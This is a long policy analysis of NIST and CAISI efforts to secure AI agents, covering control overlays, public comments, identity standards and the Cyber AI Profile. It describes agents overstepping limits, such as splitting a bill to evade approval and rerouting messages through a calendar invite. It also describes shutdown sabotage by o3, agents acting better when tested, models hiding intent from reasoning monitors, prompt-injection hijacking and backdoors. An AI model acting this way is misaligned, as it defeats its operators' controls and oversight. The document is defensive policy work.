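| A checkpoint that the agent cannot avoid | AC-25, Reference Monitor | No |
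| Limits on where outside text can go | AC-4, Information Flow Enforcement | Yes |
| Proof of which agent sent a message | AU-10, Non-repudiation | No, only in the high baseline |
| Approved versions of the agent's instructions | CM-14, Signed Components | No |
| A check on the model's output before a tool uses it | SI-15, Information Output Filtering | No |

For most of these needs, a control exists, but an organisation that uses the moderate baseline probably hasn't adopted it. If IR 8605D mainly explained how baseline controls apply to agents, it would leave out most of the needs in the table. NIST's method allows a better selection, since the predictive outline already includes controls outside that baseline.

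The case for something new is stronger where no attacker is involved. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), written mainly for developers of highly capable agents, describes incidents in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. Suppose the company tells the invoice agent to clear all bills by Friday, and a $9,000 bill is waiting for a clerk who is on holiday. The agent pays it in two parts of $4,500. There is no injection, and both payments are within the agent's access rights, but splitting the bill gets around the rule that a clerk decides on large amounts.

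COSAiS selects controls by starting from attacks, and this case involves no attack. The problem is more with that method than with the catalogue, since NIST wrote SP 800-53 to deal with human error and technical failure as well as hostile attacks. NIST could add such behaviour to the risk assessment for agents and then look for controls in the usual way. Definitions may need to change too. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal rules and guidance on incidents don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

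The clearest gap in the catalogue is the lack of a limit on what an agent can do in total. A company can write a spending limit into its access policy under AC-3, but the control doesn't require it to consider how much damage an agent could do by repeating a permitted action, or whether anyone could undo that damage. The moderate baseline includes an enhancement on transaction recovery, CP-10(2), which helps restore a database after a failure but cannot recover money that has reached a thief's account.

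NIST could fill this gap with a new enhancement to AC-3 or AC-6 that requires an organisation to limit the number and value of actions an agent can take without approval, with stricter limits for actions the agent cannot reverse. An assessor could check those limits as easily as the length of a password. The wording should not specify which product enforces them, because Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that a standard built around one design gives an advantage to the firms that already sell it. NIST could add the enhancement in a minor release, as it did with a few controls and enhancements in August 2025, without waiting for a sixth revision of the catalogue.

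Limits of this kind are easy to choose for payments. For a coding assistant, the organisation would have to decide how many files the agent can delete, or how many changes it can submit, before a person checks its work. A sensible number for a test project could be far too high for the software that runs a bank.

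## What did CAISI ask about agent security, and what was it told?

While NIST's cybersecurity staff were planning the agent overlays, CAISI asked the public how to secure agents. It published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) in the Federal Register on January 8, 2026, under docket number NIST-2025-0035, and took comments until March 9. CAISI said it might use the replies to test AI systems and write technical guidelines. The request imposed no duties and did not commit CAISI to any particular guidance.

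### What the request covered

CAISI asked only about agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. The invoice agent qualifies because it sends money, but a model that summarises invoices does not. CAISI also ruled out general comments on generative AI and comments on criminals who use agents for cyberattacks. It set aside weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as faulty login systems.

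CAISI sorted the remaining risks, which come from the model inside the agent, by their source. One source is adversarial data, as in data poisoning or indirect prompt injection. Another is an insecure model, one with a deliberately built backdoor. An invoice agent with a backdoor might work normally until an invoice contains a certain phrase. The last is a model that misbehaves without any attacker, for example through specification gaming. This means meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose, as the agent that splits the $9,000 bill does.

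The request contained 24 questions in five groups. CAISI marked nine of them as priorities for people who had little time.

| Group | Subject | Priority questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Threats | Which threats are unique to agents (1a), and how they are changing (1d) |
| 2 | Security practices | Which controls help and how mature they are (2a), and which existing guidelines are relevant and in use (2e) |
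| 3 | Assessment | How to find weaknesses during development and detect incidents later (3a), and how to assess a particular agent (3b) |
| 4 | Deployment environments | How to restrict where an agent can act (4a), how to undo unwanted actions (4b) and how to monitor for threats (4d) |
| 5 | Policy, research, other countries and other fields | None |

CAISI did not prioritize question 1(e), on multi-agent systems, although NIST plans an overlay for them. None of the 24 questions was about who should pay when an agent causes harm. CAISI used the word "mandatory" only once, when it asked whether mandatory or public disclosures could create new vulnerabilities.

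### The official summary

More than 930 organisations and individuals replied, according to the docket figure in Cybersecurity Dive. Wallsten and Oh Lam, in their review for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, put the number of substantive comments at more than 80.

CAISI published its own overview of the comments in May 2026 as NIST AI 800-5, which is not guidance. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that security worries are holding back adoption. Commenters also widely agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. The roles they saw for government included offering guidance on implementation, helping organisations share information and promoting standards.

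Some of this agreement came from how CAISI framed its questions. It asked which threats are unique to agents, so anyone who thought agents were ordinary software had little reason to respond. Many commenters also sell products for identifying, monitoring or isolating agents, and benefit if buyers believe existing tools are inadequate.

The claim about old principles has better support, because some commenters explained what goes wrong. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a lightly adapted version of the AI company Perplexity's submission, points out that security on desktop computers assumes a human user. People get broad access because most of them act in good faith, the rest fear being caught, and everyone works fairly slowly. A clerk would need all day to send a hundred false payments and might go to prison for it, while a hijacked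 agent could send them in minutes and would not be deterred by the threat of prison.

Commenters disagreed more about how serious the danger already was. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the attacks it described came from its own research and red-teaming, not from observed incidents, and that most attackers still earned more from phishing and ransomware. Li and colleagues cited recorded vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that connects AI models to a user's files and messaging apps. In one, a single click let an attacker run code on the user's machine. The attack did not depend on the model's behaviour, so better training would not have prevented it.

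The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, took the most alarmed view. In *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) wrote on its behalf that guidance should start from the worst behaviour found in tests. One of his examples is an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. The result matters for shutdown controls because it shows that a model can sabotage them. It does not measure how often agents in real use resist being switched off, and no submission had good figures on that.

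### Harm without an attacker

Anthropic's most original argument was about agents that nobody has attacked. In one example, an agent without email access passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. In another, an agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budgets and offer letters it is allowed to read. Both agents pursue the user's goal within their permissions, but in a way the user never meant to authorise.

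According to Anthropic, NIST's published documents all assume an outside attacker or a person who misuses the system, so they have no category for failures that involve neither. The April 2024 draft of the Generative AI Profile mentioned misaligned or wrongly specified goals, but NIST dropped the passage before publishing the final version that July. Anthropic asked NIST to begin by defining terms, so that companies could at least describe such failures in comparable ways. It conceded that no definition can settle every case, because whether a shortcut is clever or unwelcome often depends on facts the agent cannot see.

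Mallah described a more threatening version, which he called a synthetic insider. This agent gradually collects data, credentials and influence through individually permitted steps, and it may behave better when it detects a test. A short red-team exercise would miss it, so he wanted evaluators to observe agents covertly, for long periods and in realistic conditions.

The two versions call for different remedies. An agent that has misunderstood its task can stop and ask. Anthropic reported that Claude asked for clarification on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate in the simplest ones. Asking helps only if the agent is trying to do what its user wants. If the agent might be hiding something, the operator needs checks that do not rely on its cooperation.

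Reading the model's written reasoning is one such check, but developers can make this check unreliable. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), discusses OpenAI research on how this happens. Penalising a model for bad intentions that a monitor finds in its reasoning teaches the model to hide them while it continues to misbehave.

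### Who should be responsible?

Anthropic divides an agent into four layers: the model, its tools, the harness (the software that runs the model step by step and passes its requests to the tools) and the environment where they all run. Anthropic says model developers should make the model harder to manipulate, while deployers should isolate the agent, limit its access and keep logs. It argues that the harness and the environment determine how much damage a failure does.

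This puts a large share of the work on deployers, which benefits a company that sells models. The argument is still sound, because no model resisted every attack in CAISI's tests or the Gray Swan competition. But "deployer" can mean two different firms. If a small company buys a finished invoice agent, the vendor builds the harness and the buyer may have no way to inspect it. The buyer can set the $5,000 limit but depends on the vendor to enforce it where the model cannot interfere.

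Hayum and colleagues expect most users to skip any security step that requires manual effort, so they want developers to build in safe settings and organisations to add their own policies. They also doubt that an agent should choose when to consult a person, because an agent that takes 50 actions and presents three for approval gives the user only an illusion of oversight.

Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, support part of this. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic concludes that experienced users oversaw the agent differently, not less. That is reasonable for programmers at their screens, but an invoice agent that runs overnight has nobody to interrupt it, so its owner would need the safe defaults that Hayum and colleagues recommend.

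Mallah argued that tort, consumer protection and computer fraud statutes already make developers and deployers liable for harm their systems cause, and that organisations will improve security once they understand this. NIST cannot decide liability, so he asked it to work with the authorities that can. He wanted state attorneys general, for example, to make clear that liability falls on developers, deployers and users, and never on the agent itself.

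The three parties named as liable could still dispute how to share a loss. After a false payment of $4,900, the company could blame the vendor for connecting a public mailbox to a payment tool, the vendor could blame the model developer, and the developer could say it had warned both of them about prompt injection. The dispute gets harder when several agents are involved because, as Li and colleagues note, there may be no single component responsible for the result.

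The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents more than 270 North American research organisations, asked NIST to define accountable roles for AI coding agents, such as a code owner, a security reviewer and a model operator (Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues, 2026, *CRA and CCC’s Response to the Notice of Request for Information*). An assessor could easily check whether a company has filled these roles.

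A named person can be accountable for an agent only if they can find out what it did. Greenstadt and colleagues write that there is no way yet to audit an agent's actions, whereas Mallah considers audit logging a mature technique that companies have failed to adopt. They may be describing different tasks. A log can prove what the agent read and whom it paid, but not why the model followed the instructions in the email. Hayum and colleagues also consider the reason much harder to trace.

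### How prescriptive should guidance be?

The submissions asked for quite different documents. The table runs roughly from the least to the most prescriptive.

| Submission | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Shared terms, methods of measurement, reusable test environments and a clearinghouse for good practice |
| Hayum and colleagues | Open standards for identifying agents, a common list of suspicious behaviours and voluntary rules on keeping records |
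| Li and colleagues | A reference architecture with several layers of defence, usable as a checklist |
| Greenstadt and colleagues | Testable practices for human oversight, including approval steps and measures of whether the oversight is adequate |
| Mallah | Minimum requirements in federal purchasing, a mandatory list of each agent's components and mandatory incident reports |

Anthropic argued that designers are still experimenting, so a prescriptive rule written for today's multi-agent systems might not fit the designs that turn out to be safest. Trade associations made similar arguments. TechNet, which represents technology companies, warned in comments quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that premature mandates "could freeze security approaches in place" before anyone knew which worked best. It recommended the approach of aviation regulators, who set standards for results and leave aircraft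 design to manufacturers.

Mallah also cited aviation, but for its mandatory incident reports and independent investigations. The two lessons are compatible, and TechNet's depends partly on Mallah's. A regulator can safely leave the design open if it learns about failures and can act on them. NIST cannot make companies report anything, so an agent standard that specified only results would lack this safeguard. Mallah argued that voluntary reports are not enough because companies have good reasons not to disclose incidents.

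The submissions differed in their general positions but were closer on the need for fixed rules outside the model. Li and colleagues consider lists of permitted tools and human confirmation the most mature defences available. Mallah wants such controls to come first, because a second AI model that supervises the agent might be vulnerable to the same attacks. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, recommends combining fixed controls with defences that reason about the situation.

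The Perplexity and CNAS submissions both describe CaMeL, a design that shows what the fixed layer could do. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as code. A separate model reads the untrusted material, so an instruction hidden there cannot add a step to the plan. With only this separation, the invoice agent could still follow its plan to read, match and pay the invoice, but use the attacker's account number from the email. CaMeL therefore also records where each value came from, and ordinary code checks that origin before a tool uses the value. This check could block any account number taken from an email.

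Someone still has to write the rules, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to list every legitimate sequence of actions for an agent that accepts any request. Hayum and colleagues add that a written summary has few features for a rule to check, so a person may need to read it. These limits suggest a middle course, in which NIST could ask for a check outside the model on risky actions and let the supplier design it. That would be firmer than Anthropic's clearinghouse, though NIST could prescribe less for open-ended assistants.

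Anthropic suggested that governments should, where appropriate, write expectations about measurement into regulation. For example, a bank might then have to test its agent against prompt injection in a standard way, but could still choose its own defences.

### What would it cost?

Commenters said much more about the kinds of cost than about the amounts. Hayum and colleagues cite one figure, about 1% extra computing for a recent Anthropic system that screens chatbots for attempts to get around their safeguards. They don't know how much computing equally good protection for agents would need, because developers have yet to extend these methods to prompt injection at scale.

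False alarms may cost more than the computing needed to run a detector. Li and colleagues explain that when nearly all inputs are legitimate, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the company with the invoice agent receives 10,000 emails a month, ten of them malicious. A detector that catches nine of those ten and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate emails would raise about 109 alarms, about 100 of them false. Someone would have to check them all, or the company would leave legitimate suppliers unpaid. The problem would be worse for an agent that reads web pages and tool results all day, and each check would also slow the agent down.

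Human approval also takes time and attention. Anthropic argues that a person who has to approve every step might as well do the task themselves. Anthropic and Perplexity both warn that people who see too many requests start to approve them without reading them. Li and colleagues propose that users set a level of risk above which the agent must ask for approval. They also suggest research on access rules that limit the total risk an agent may take on. Such rules would help with the hundred small false invoices.

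Hayum and colleagues propose that companies voluntarily keep data about agents' behaviour, though not the full content of their work, for a minimum period such as 30 days, so that investigators could reconstruct an incident. This would have a commercial cost for some AI providers, which attract business customers by promising to store nothing. Those customers may have legal or competitive reasons for wanting that.

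Greenstadt and colleagues worried that rules designed for companies with millions of users could stop small university experiments that would have helped make agents safer. They described one university system that was considering "AI Risk Officers" who would have to approve AI research in advance, and they doubted that anyone had the expertise for the job. Mallah was less worried about cost and expected better security to make the public and businesses more willing to use agents.

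Wallsten and Oh Lam asked who would bear the costs. Compliance is harder for small firms, and ACT, an association of app developers, was the only commenter they found that raised this problem directly. ACT warned NIST not to assume that everyone has the resources of a giant cloud company. Wallsten and Oh Lam see little danger for now that one firm will capture the standards, because the commenters work on many different parts of an agent and no part is concentrated enough for one firm to dominate.

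Others did raise competition, but in terms of market access. TechNet wanted agent identification systems to be interoperable so that they would not shut out newcomers. Anthropic feared that companies between agents and websites would use identification to block agents or charge them for access. Hayum and colleagues accepted more exclusion. They proposed that a developer or cloud provider vouch for an agent's identity, which might leave an agent on its owner's computer with nobody to vouch for it. They thought this could be an advantage. However, other firms' agents could then refuse to deal with those of a small developer who runs an open model to save money.

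### Who is missing from the record?

CAISI addressed its request mainly to developers, deployers and security researchers, and Wallsten and Oh Lam's list of filers reflects this. It includes Google, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and many security firms, along with JPMorgan Chase, two banking associations and one state regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency. No union, consumer organisation, hospital or local government is on the list, nor are the AI developers Meta and xAI.

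The list leaves out CNAS, the Future of Life Institute and the CRA, which all replied, so some of the other missing groups may well have sent one of the more than 930 replies too. Still, the best-known evidence comes mostly from firms that build agents or sell protection for them. A supplier whose confidential prices leaked through someone else's agent would probably care less about adoption than about who must notify and compensate it.

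The rules for comments also kept out some evidence. CAISI asked for concrete examples and case studies, but it planned to post every relevant comment unredacted and told people to leave out confidential business information. A company that had lost money to a hijacked agent therefore had good reason not to describe the attack. The CRA's letter is dated March 11, two days after the deadline, and CAISI had warned that it might not consider late comments.

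The detailed submissions did not cover all the priority questions either. Anthropic and CNAS each answered four of the nine under their own headings, and Perplexity answered two. None of the three answered 4(b), on undoing an agent's actions, but OpenAI and Lockheed Martin addressed it. Mallah answered that nobody can recall a sent message or a settled payment, so he recommended preferring reversible actions and holding outgoing ones in a queue before they take effect. A company could, for example, hold all of an agent's payments until the next morning so that a clerk has time to cancel them.

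### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI chose a general approach before the comment period ended. On February 17, 2026, almost three weeks before the deadline, it launched a programme described in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The aim is for people to adopt agents with confidence and for agents from different makers to work together. CAISI runs the programme with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and other agencies.

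The initiative has three pillars, which NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes in more detail:

- Industry leads the development of agent standards. NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps and writes voluntary guidelines to inform the work, and the government promotes American leadership in international standards bodies.
- Open-source communities develop the protocols through which agents communicate. NIST tries to remove obstacles to making them compatible, and NSF pays for work on their security.
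- NIST does research on agent identity and security, including tests that could help consumers compare products.

This is close to what Anthropic later requested. The company had created the Model Context Protocol and donated it to the Linux Foundation, and it urged CAISI to take observer or advisory roles in such industry-led bodies. None of the pillars provides for Mallah's mandatory incident reports. The comments could still influence what the voluntary guidelines recommend, but CAISI had already committed to industry-led standards.

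NIST also planned listening sessions, starting in April 2026, on what keeps particular sectors from adopting AI, with a focus on agents. It intended to use them to choose concrete projects. People had until March 20 to register their interest. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) said the sessions would be virtual and would include finance, and advised institutions to take part early, before the standards began to influence purchasing requirements and supervisors. Because the sessions focus on adoption, they are a better source on what buyers want than on harm to outsiders.

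At the launch, NIST promised further research and guidelines in the coming months but gave no dates. Its laboratory had already published the concept paper on agent identity, with comments due by April 2, and AI 800-5 followed in May. Later NIST documents address some of the commenters' concerns, though the comments may not have prompted them. The October 2026 practices on incidents, written with the NSA and CISA, include a term for an agent's harmful "uninstructed" actions. Anthropic had requested this kind of vocabulary. In November, NIST added an index of attacks on agents to the draft of its attack taxonomy.

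## How does NIST propose to identify agents and limit their authority?

An agent needs a login to use a mailbox or a payment service, and the quickest option is to lend it an existing one. The company with the invoice agent could give it a clerk's password or the login for a service account, which is an account for programs rather than people. With the clerk's password, the payment service records the clerk as the payer, and an investigator can't tell her payments from the agent's. If the agent shares a service account with four other programs, the log shows only that one of the five acted. In both cases the agent also gets all of the account's permissions, whether or not it needs them for its task.

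*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical team that, on a tight deadline, runs a procurement agent on an existing service account with broad permissions. Within two weeks, the agent has awarded orders without competition, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix" that the finance system approved automatically. Investigators have chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs, but they cannot explain what happened from any single record.

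A shared login mixes up four things that identity specialists keep apart:

- **Identification** gives the agent a name of its own, so that the company can tell it from the clerk and from other software.
- **Authentication** is the proof that whoever uses a name is entitled to it. People use passwords or fingerprints, and software usually uses a cryptographic key.
- **Authorization** determines what the holder of the name may do, such as paying up to $5,000.
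- **Delegation** passes part of one party's authority to another. The accounts manager may pay suppliers, and she lets the agent do so for her within limits.

Access controls such as AC-6 require an organisation to limit authorization, but they do not specify how an agent shows another system whose authority it is using.

### The concept paper of February 2026

In a draft concept paper open for comment from February 5 to April 2, 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards can work for agents. The main product would be a practice guide describing an example system that the center's staff build in their laboratories from commercial products, and what they learn from building it.

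NIST asked about identification, authentication, authorization, audit records and prompt injection, as well as how organisations use agents. Some of the questions cover routine administration, such as how to issue, renew and revoke an agent's keys. Others have no obvious answer, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, how an agent might convey the intent behind an action, and how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions a task will need. NIST also asked how to judge the sensitivity of information that an agent has combined from several sources. This matters because documents that may each be harmless can reveal sensitive information together, as in Anthropic's example of an agent that works out salaries from budgets and offer letters.

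The paper suggests three use cases, all inside organisations. Agents could help staff with everyday work such as calendars and policy documents, analyse security data and act on it, or develop and deploy software. The invoice agent is closest to the first. NIST left out systems that only answer from a model's training data or from documents they look up. It also left out agents from untrusted outside sources, because an organisation can see and control much more of what its own agents do. This makes the project manageable, but an online shop that deals with strangers' shopping agents would have to wait for a later phase.

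### What the existing standards do

Of the six standards NIST listed, three matter most for the invoice agent.

**OAuth 2.0** lets a person give a program limited access to their account without sharing their password. For example, to let a travel app read their calendar, a person logs in with the calendar provider and approves the request. The provider then issues the app a token, a piece of data that works only for the approved actions and usually only for a limited time. The person can cancel the app's access without changing their password.

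**SPIFFE**, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, gives identities to running software. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* explains that a program presents evidence about its code and its platform to an attestation service, which checks it and issues a short-lived identity document. The program therefore doesn't need a permanent secret that a thief could copy. The document identifies the software but doesn't show whom the software is working for.

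The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to tools, relies on OAuth to control which tools an agent may use and is not itself an identity system.

The other three have supporting roles. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth to confirm who has logged in. SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, creates, updates and removes accounts across many systems, so the company could remove its agent's accounts from all of them at once. Next Generation Access Control bases permissions on attributes and can change those permissions after an event, which would suit an agent that needs the payment tool for only a minute. NIST also planned to apply its own guidelines, including those on protecting tokens from theft and misuse, which NIST (2026) finalized on September 15.

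### The articles of August and October 2026

The center has since started a series of blog articles that explain its thinking but are not formal guidance. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo published the first, *Back to the Future*, on August 27, 2026, drawing on comments on the concept paper. They argue that companies are repeating old mistakes in their hurry to use agents, including the use of shared credentials.

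Another mistake is to give an agent a key that works for months. An API key is the code a program uses to call an online service. Anyone who obtains an ordinary API key can use it, and people often leave such keys in configuration files and logs. The remedies are short-lived tokens and Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which ties a token to a cryptographic key so that a stolen token is useless without that key.

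Modern tokens can still grant too much access. A traditional token might allow "payments" in general, while an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can restrict a token to a particular transaction. NIST also warns against running an agent under a user's account on their own computer, as many programmers do with coding assistants. The agent then has most of the programmer's access, and its actions appear in the logs as the programmer's. A sandbox, a closed-off environment with few connections, reduces the damage the agent can do.

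The last mistake is to ask a person for approval too often. NIST compares this to an attack in which criminals who have someone's password send login requests to the victim's phone until the victim accepts one. MCP's elicitation feature, which lets an agent ask its user for more information during a task, adds another danger. A hijacked agent could use it to ask for a password, although the protocol's rules warn against requesting sensitive information this way. NIST mentions an alternative called "flight plans", in which a person approves a series of actions in advance. The accounts manager might approve 40 matched invoices at once. This would interrupt her less often, but a careless approval would do more harm.

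On October 27, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and three colleagues, 2026) turned from bad habits to the design of systems that manage agents' identities.

The demonstration had not begun as of mid-November 2026. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page still gave the status as "Soliciting Comments", described the project as "potential" and listed a draft project description among the future steps. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk announcement, reports more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper (Galluzzo, 2026). NCCoE had published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and was accepting further comments with no deadline.

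The intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that the federal government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### One payment, step by step

The following example, which is not a NIST design, shows how the standards could work together when the invoice agent pays a genuine $480 bill.

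1. The accounts manager logs in through OpenID Connect. She authorises the agent to pay invoices that match a purchase order, up to $5,000 each, until the end of the month. The company's authorization server, the system that issues tokens, stores this grant.
2. The agent starts running. The attestation service checks its code and the server it runs on, and gives it a SPIFFE identity document that is valid for an hour.
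3. The agent matches the invoice to an order and asks the authorization server for permission to pay. It presents its identity document, and the server looks up the manager's grant. The server issues a token that names both the manager and the agent, along with the amount and the supplier's bank account. The token expires after five minutes, and only the payment service accepts it.
4. The agent calls the payment tool through MCP. It sends the token with a proof signed with its private key.
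5. The payment service checks the token and the proof, compares the order with the token, and forwards the payment to the bank under the company's own credential. The bank verifies that credential and checks that the payment is within the account's limits.

| Credential | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's login | Someone with the manager's login approved the grant | Whether she would have approved this payment |
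| The agent's SPIFFE document | The registered software is running on the company's server | What the model has read |
| The access token | The authorization server allowed this agent to make this payment for the manager | Whether the invoice is genuine |
| The agent's signed proof | The sender holds the key that belongs to the token | Why the agent is paying |
| The company's credential at the bank | The order comes from the company | Whether a person or an agent started it |

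The company can now show who granted the authority, which agent used it and for which payment. If the agent had used the clerk's password, the log would have shown only that the clerk paid $480. The company can also shut the agent out without locking the clerk out of her account.

The record is weakest at the bank, which may never learn that an agent was involved. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification for passing authorization details along a chain of people and agents. But the bank would have to accept the company's identifiers, and NIST's project focuses on systems that one organisation controls.

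### When every credential is correct

Suppose an attacker now sends the false invoice for $4,900, and its hidden text hijacks the agent. The agent requests a token to pay $4,900 into the attacker's account. If the authorization server only compares the amount with the manager's limit, it issues the token. Every later check succeeds because the software is the registered agent, the signature is valid and the payment matches the token. A precise token gives no protection here because the hijacked agent supplied the details.

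The company can stop this payment by having the authorization server take the account number from the supplier register instead of from the agent, and refuse payments without a matching order. But these are rules about paying invoices, which no identity standard provides. They also would not stop a hijacked agent from paying a genuine bill correctly while writing a competitor's price in the reference line.

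In its concept paper, NIST asked which controls help prevent prompt injection and which limit the harm afterwards, and it listed data-flow tracking among the project's possible subjects. An organisation would record where prompts and other inputs came from and use this to decide what the agent may do. The payment service could then reject an account number that came from an email, much as the CaMeL design does. Data-flow tracking is the part of the plan that deals most directly with hijacking, but none of the six standards, as NIST describes them, provides for such a record.

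In the August article, NIST warned that even a strictly limited agent may gain more access by exploiting vulnerabilities or finding forgotten credentials. If someone once emailed an administrator's password to the accounts department, the invoice agent could find it in the mailbox it reads. The company would have to clean up old passwords across its systems before it could rely on the limits in the agent's token.

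### Do standards made for people and fixed software suit agents?

NIST thinks existing standards are the right foundation for identifying agents and limiting their authority. It accepts that these standards need to evolve, but argues that companies can already use short-lived, tightly limited credentials and that many don't.

Some respondents wanted a bigger change. Aegis Labs (2026), which promotes its own specification, told NIST that agents are a third class of actor, distinct from people and service accounts, and need their own authorization model. OAuth doesn't require predictable behavior, so it doesn't exclude agents for being less predictable than a payroll program, and an authorization server can issue a different token for every task. The hard part is deciding what each token should allow, and defining a new class of actor would not make that easier.

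A reader commenting on the August article objected that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". That is true, as it is for a clerk who can make payments and decides to steal. Companies still restrict the clerk's access, and they add safeguards such as audits and a second signature. The objection is a good reason not to rely on identity alone, but it doesn't show that the existing standards are wrong for agents.

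Another reader pointed out that authorisation happens at one moment, while an agent may later switch tools, delegate work or find another route to its goal. Each step can be valid even though the steps together no longer match what the user authorised. Checking every request helps, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a stricter method for chains of agents. Each delegation carries a signed record of who authorised whom, when and for what, and permissions can only narrow along the chain.

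In the three-agent version of the invoice case, this would stop the reading agent from passing on payment rights it never had. Like signed messages, it would not stop that agent from passing on a false account number.

SpruceID, a company that builds digital identity systems, compares prompt injection to a presentation attack on a biometric system, such as holding a photograph up to a face scanner, in its *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026). The comparison is useful because it treats deception as something a system should expect and test for. But a face scanner only has to decide whether it sees a particular living person, whereas an agent has to interpret almost any text. SpruceID's more practical proposal is that an agent's request for extra access should make sense to an approver who hasn't followed the task or read the agent's earlier messages.

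Agents' identities are harder to secure with existing standards when the agents belong to different companies. A commenter from Hushmesh argued that anyone who accepts an agent's credentials also relies on its operator's staff, keys and infrastructure, and that these dependencies accumulate when agents from several organisations work together. The company wants a new cryptographic foundation that would make these dependencies verifiable. Banks already accept similar risks from business customers they know and manage them through contracts and payment limits, but this approach works much less well for two agents whose owners don't know each other.

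For agents inside a company, the main obstacle may be the systems people have already installed. A threat-modelling group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, told CAISI that users and agents expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are still maturing in use. A vendor commenting on the August article said that people share credentials because it is the fastest way to get an agent working, and that guidance won't change this unless the safe method is also the easiest. NIST makes the same point about consumers. A tested example built from commercial products would give companies a safe set-up to copy, so the center has a good reason to go ahead with the demonstration.

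## What do the Cyber AI Profile and NIST's incident guidance add for agents?

The center behind the proposed identity demonstration also hosts *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a broader guide for security managers who have to fit AI in with the systems they already protect. NIST published this preliminary draft, numbered IR 8596, on December 16, 2025. Its nine authors, from NIST and the research nonprofit MITRE, apply version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework and assume that an organisation already has a working security programme. They cover only cybersecurity risks.

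The Framework has six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. These divide into categories and then into 106 subcategories, each describing a result, such as an up-to-date inventory of software. Megas and colleagues go through the subcategories with three tasks in mind:

- **Secure** means protecting an organisation's own AI systems, along with their data and suppliers. The invoice agent belongs here.
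- **Defend** means using AI for cyber defence, for example to sort alerts or block an intruder. This brings its own risks. If a detection model keeps learning from daily traffic, an attacker can set off harmless alarms until the model learns to ignore them.
- **Thwart** means resisting attackers who use AI, whether to write convincing emails or to run most of a break-in through agents.

Every subcategory gets a proposed priority for each task, from 1 (high) through 2 (moderate) to 3 (foundational, meaning important but less urgent). Megas and colleagues admit that the ranking is subjective and expect organisations to change it. Throughout the tables, they wrote "standard cybersecurity practices apply" where they found nothing specific to AI. This fits the view behind the overlays, which NIST's Victoria Pillitteri summed up at a workshop as "fancy software with a little bit extra", according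 to OODA Loop's *NIST's AI guidance pushes cybersecurity boundaries*.

### The entries that concern agents

The table lists five entries from the Govern and Identify functions. The last column is an illustration.

| Subcategory | Task and priority | Draft text, quoted or in short | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GV.RR-02, roles and responsibilities | Secure 3, Defend 1, Thwart 2 | "A human is assigned responsibility for the actions of an AI system" | Name the accounts manager as the person who answers for its payments |
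| ID.AM-02, software inventory | Defend 2 | "Inventories should include AI models, APIs, keys, agents, data", and their permissions | List the agent with its three tools and its $5,000 limit |
| ID.AM-03, network and data flows | Secure 1 | Separate the traffic of AI tools from that of people, other programs and outsiders | Notice when it contacts an address it has never used |
| ID.RA-03, threats | Secure 1 | Consider that attackers may manipulate an autonomous system into running code | Record hijacking by email as a threat |
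| ID.RA-06, responses to risk | Defend 2 | "Define conditions for disabling AI autonomy during risk response" | After one suspicious transfer, send every payment to a clerk |

Two of these entries improve on the Generative AI Profile. That profile lets a company leave AI embedded in other software off its inventory, but Megas and colleagues warn that such AI is hard to spot, especially in purchased products, and they want agents listed with their permissions. The entry on disabling autonomy is also useful because it gives a company an alternative to switching the agent off. If a clerk approves each of the agent's payments for a week, the company can still pay its suppliers while someone investigates.

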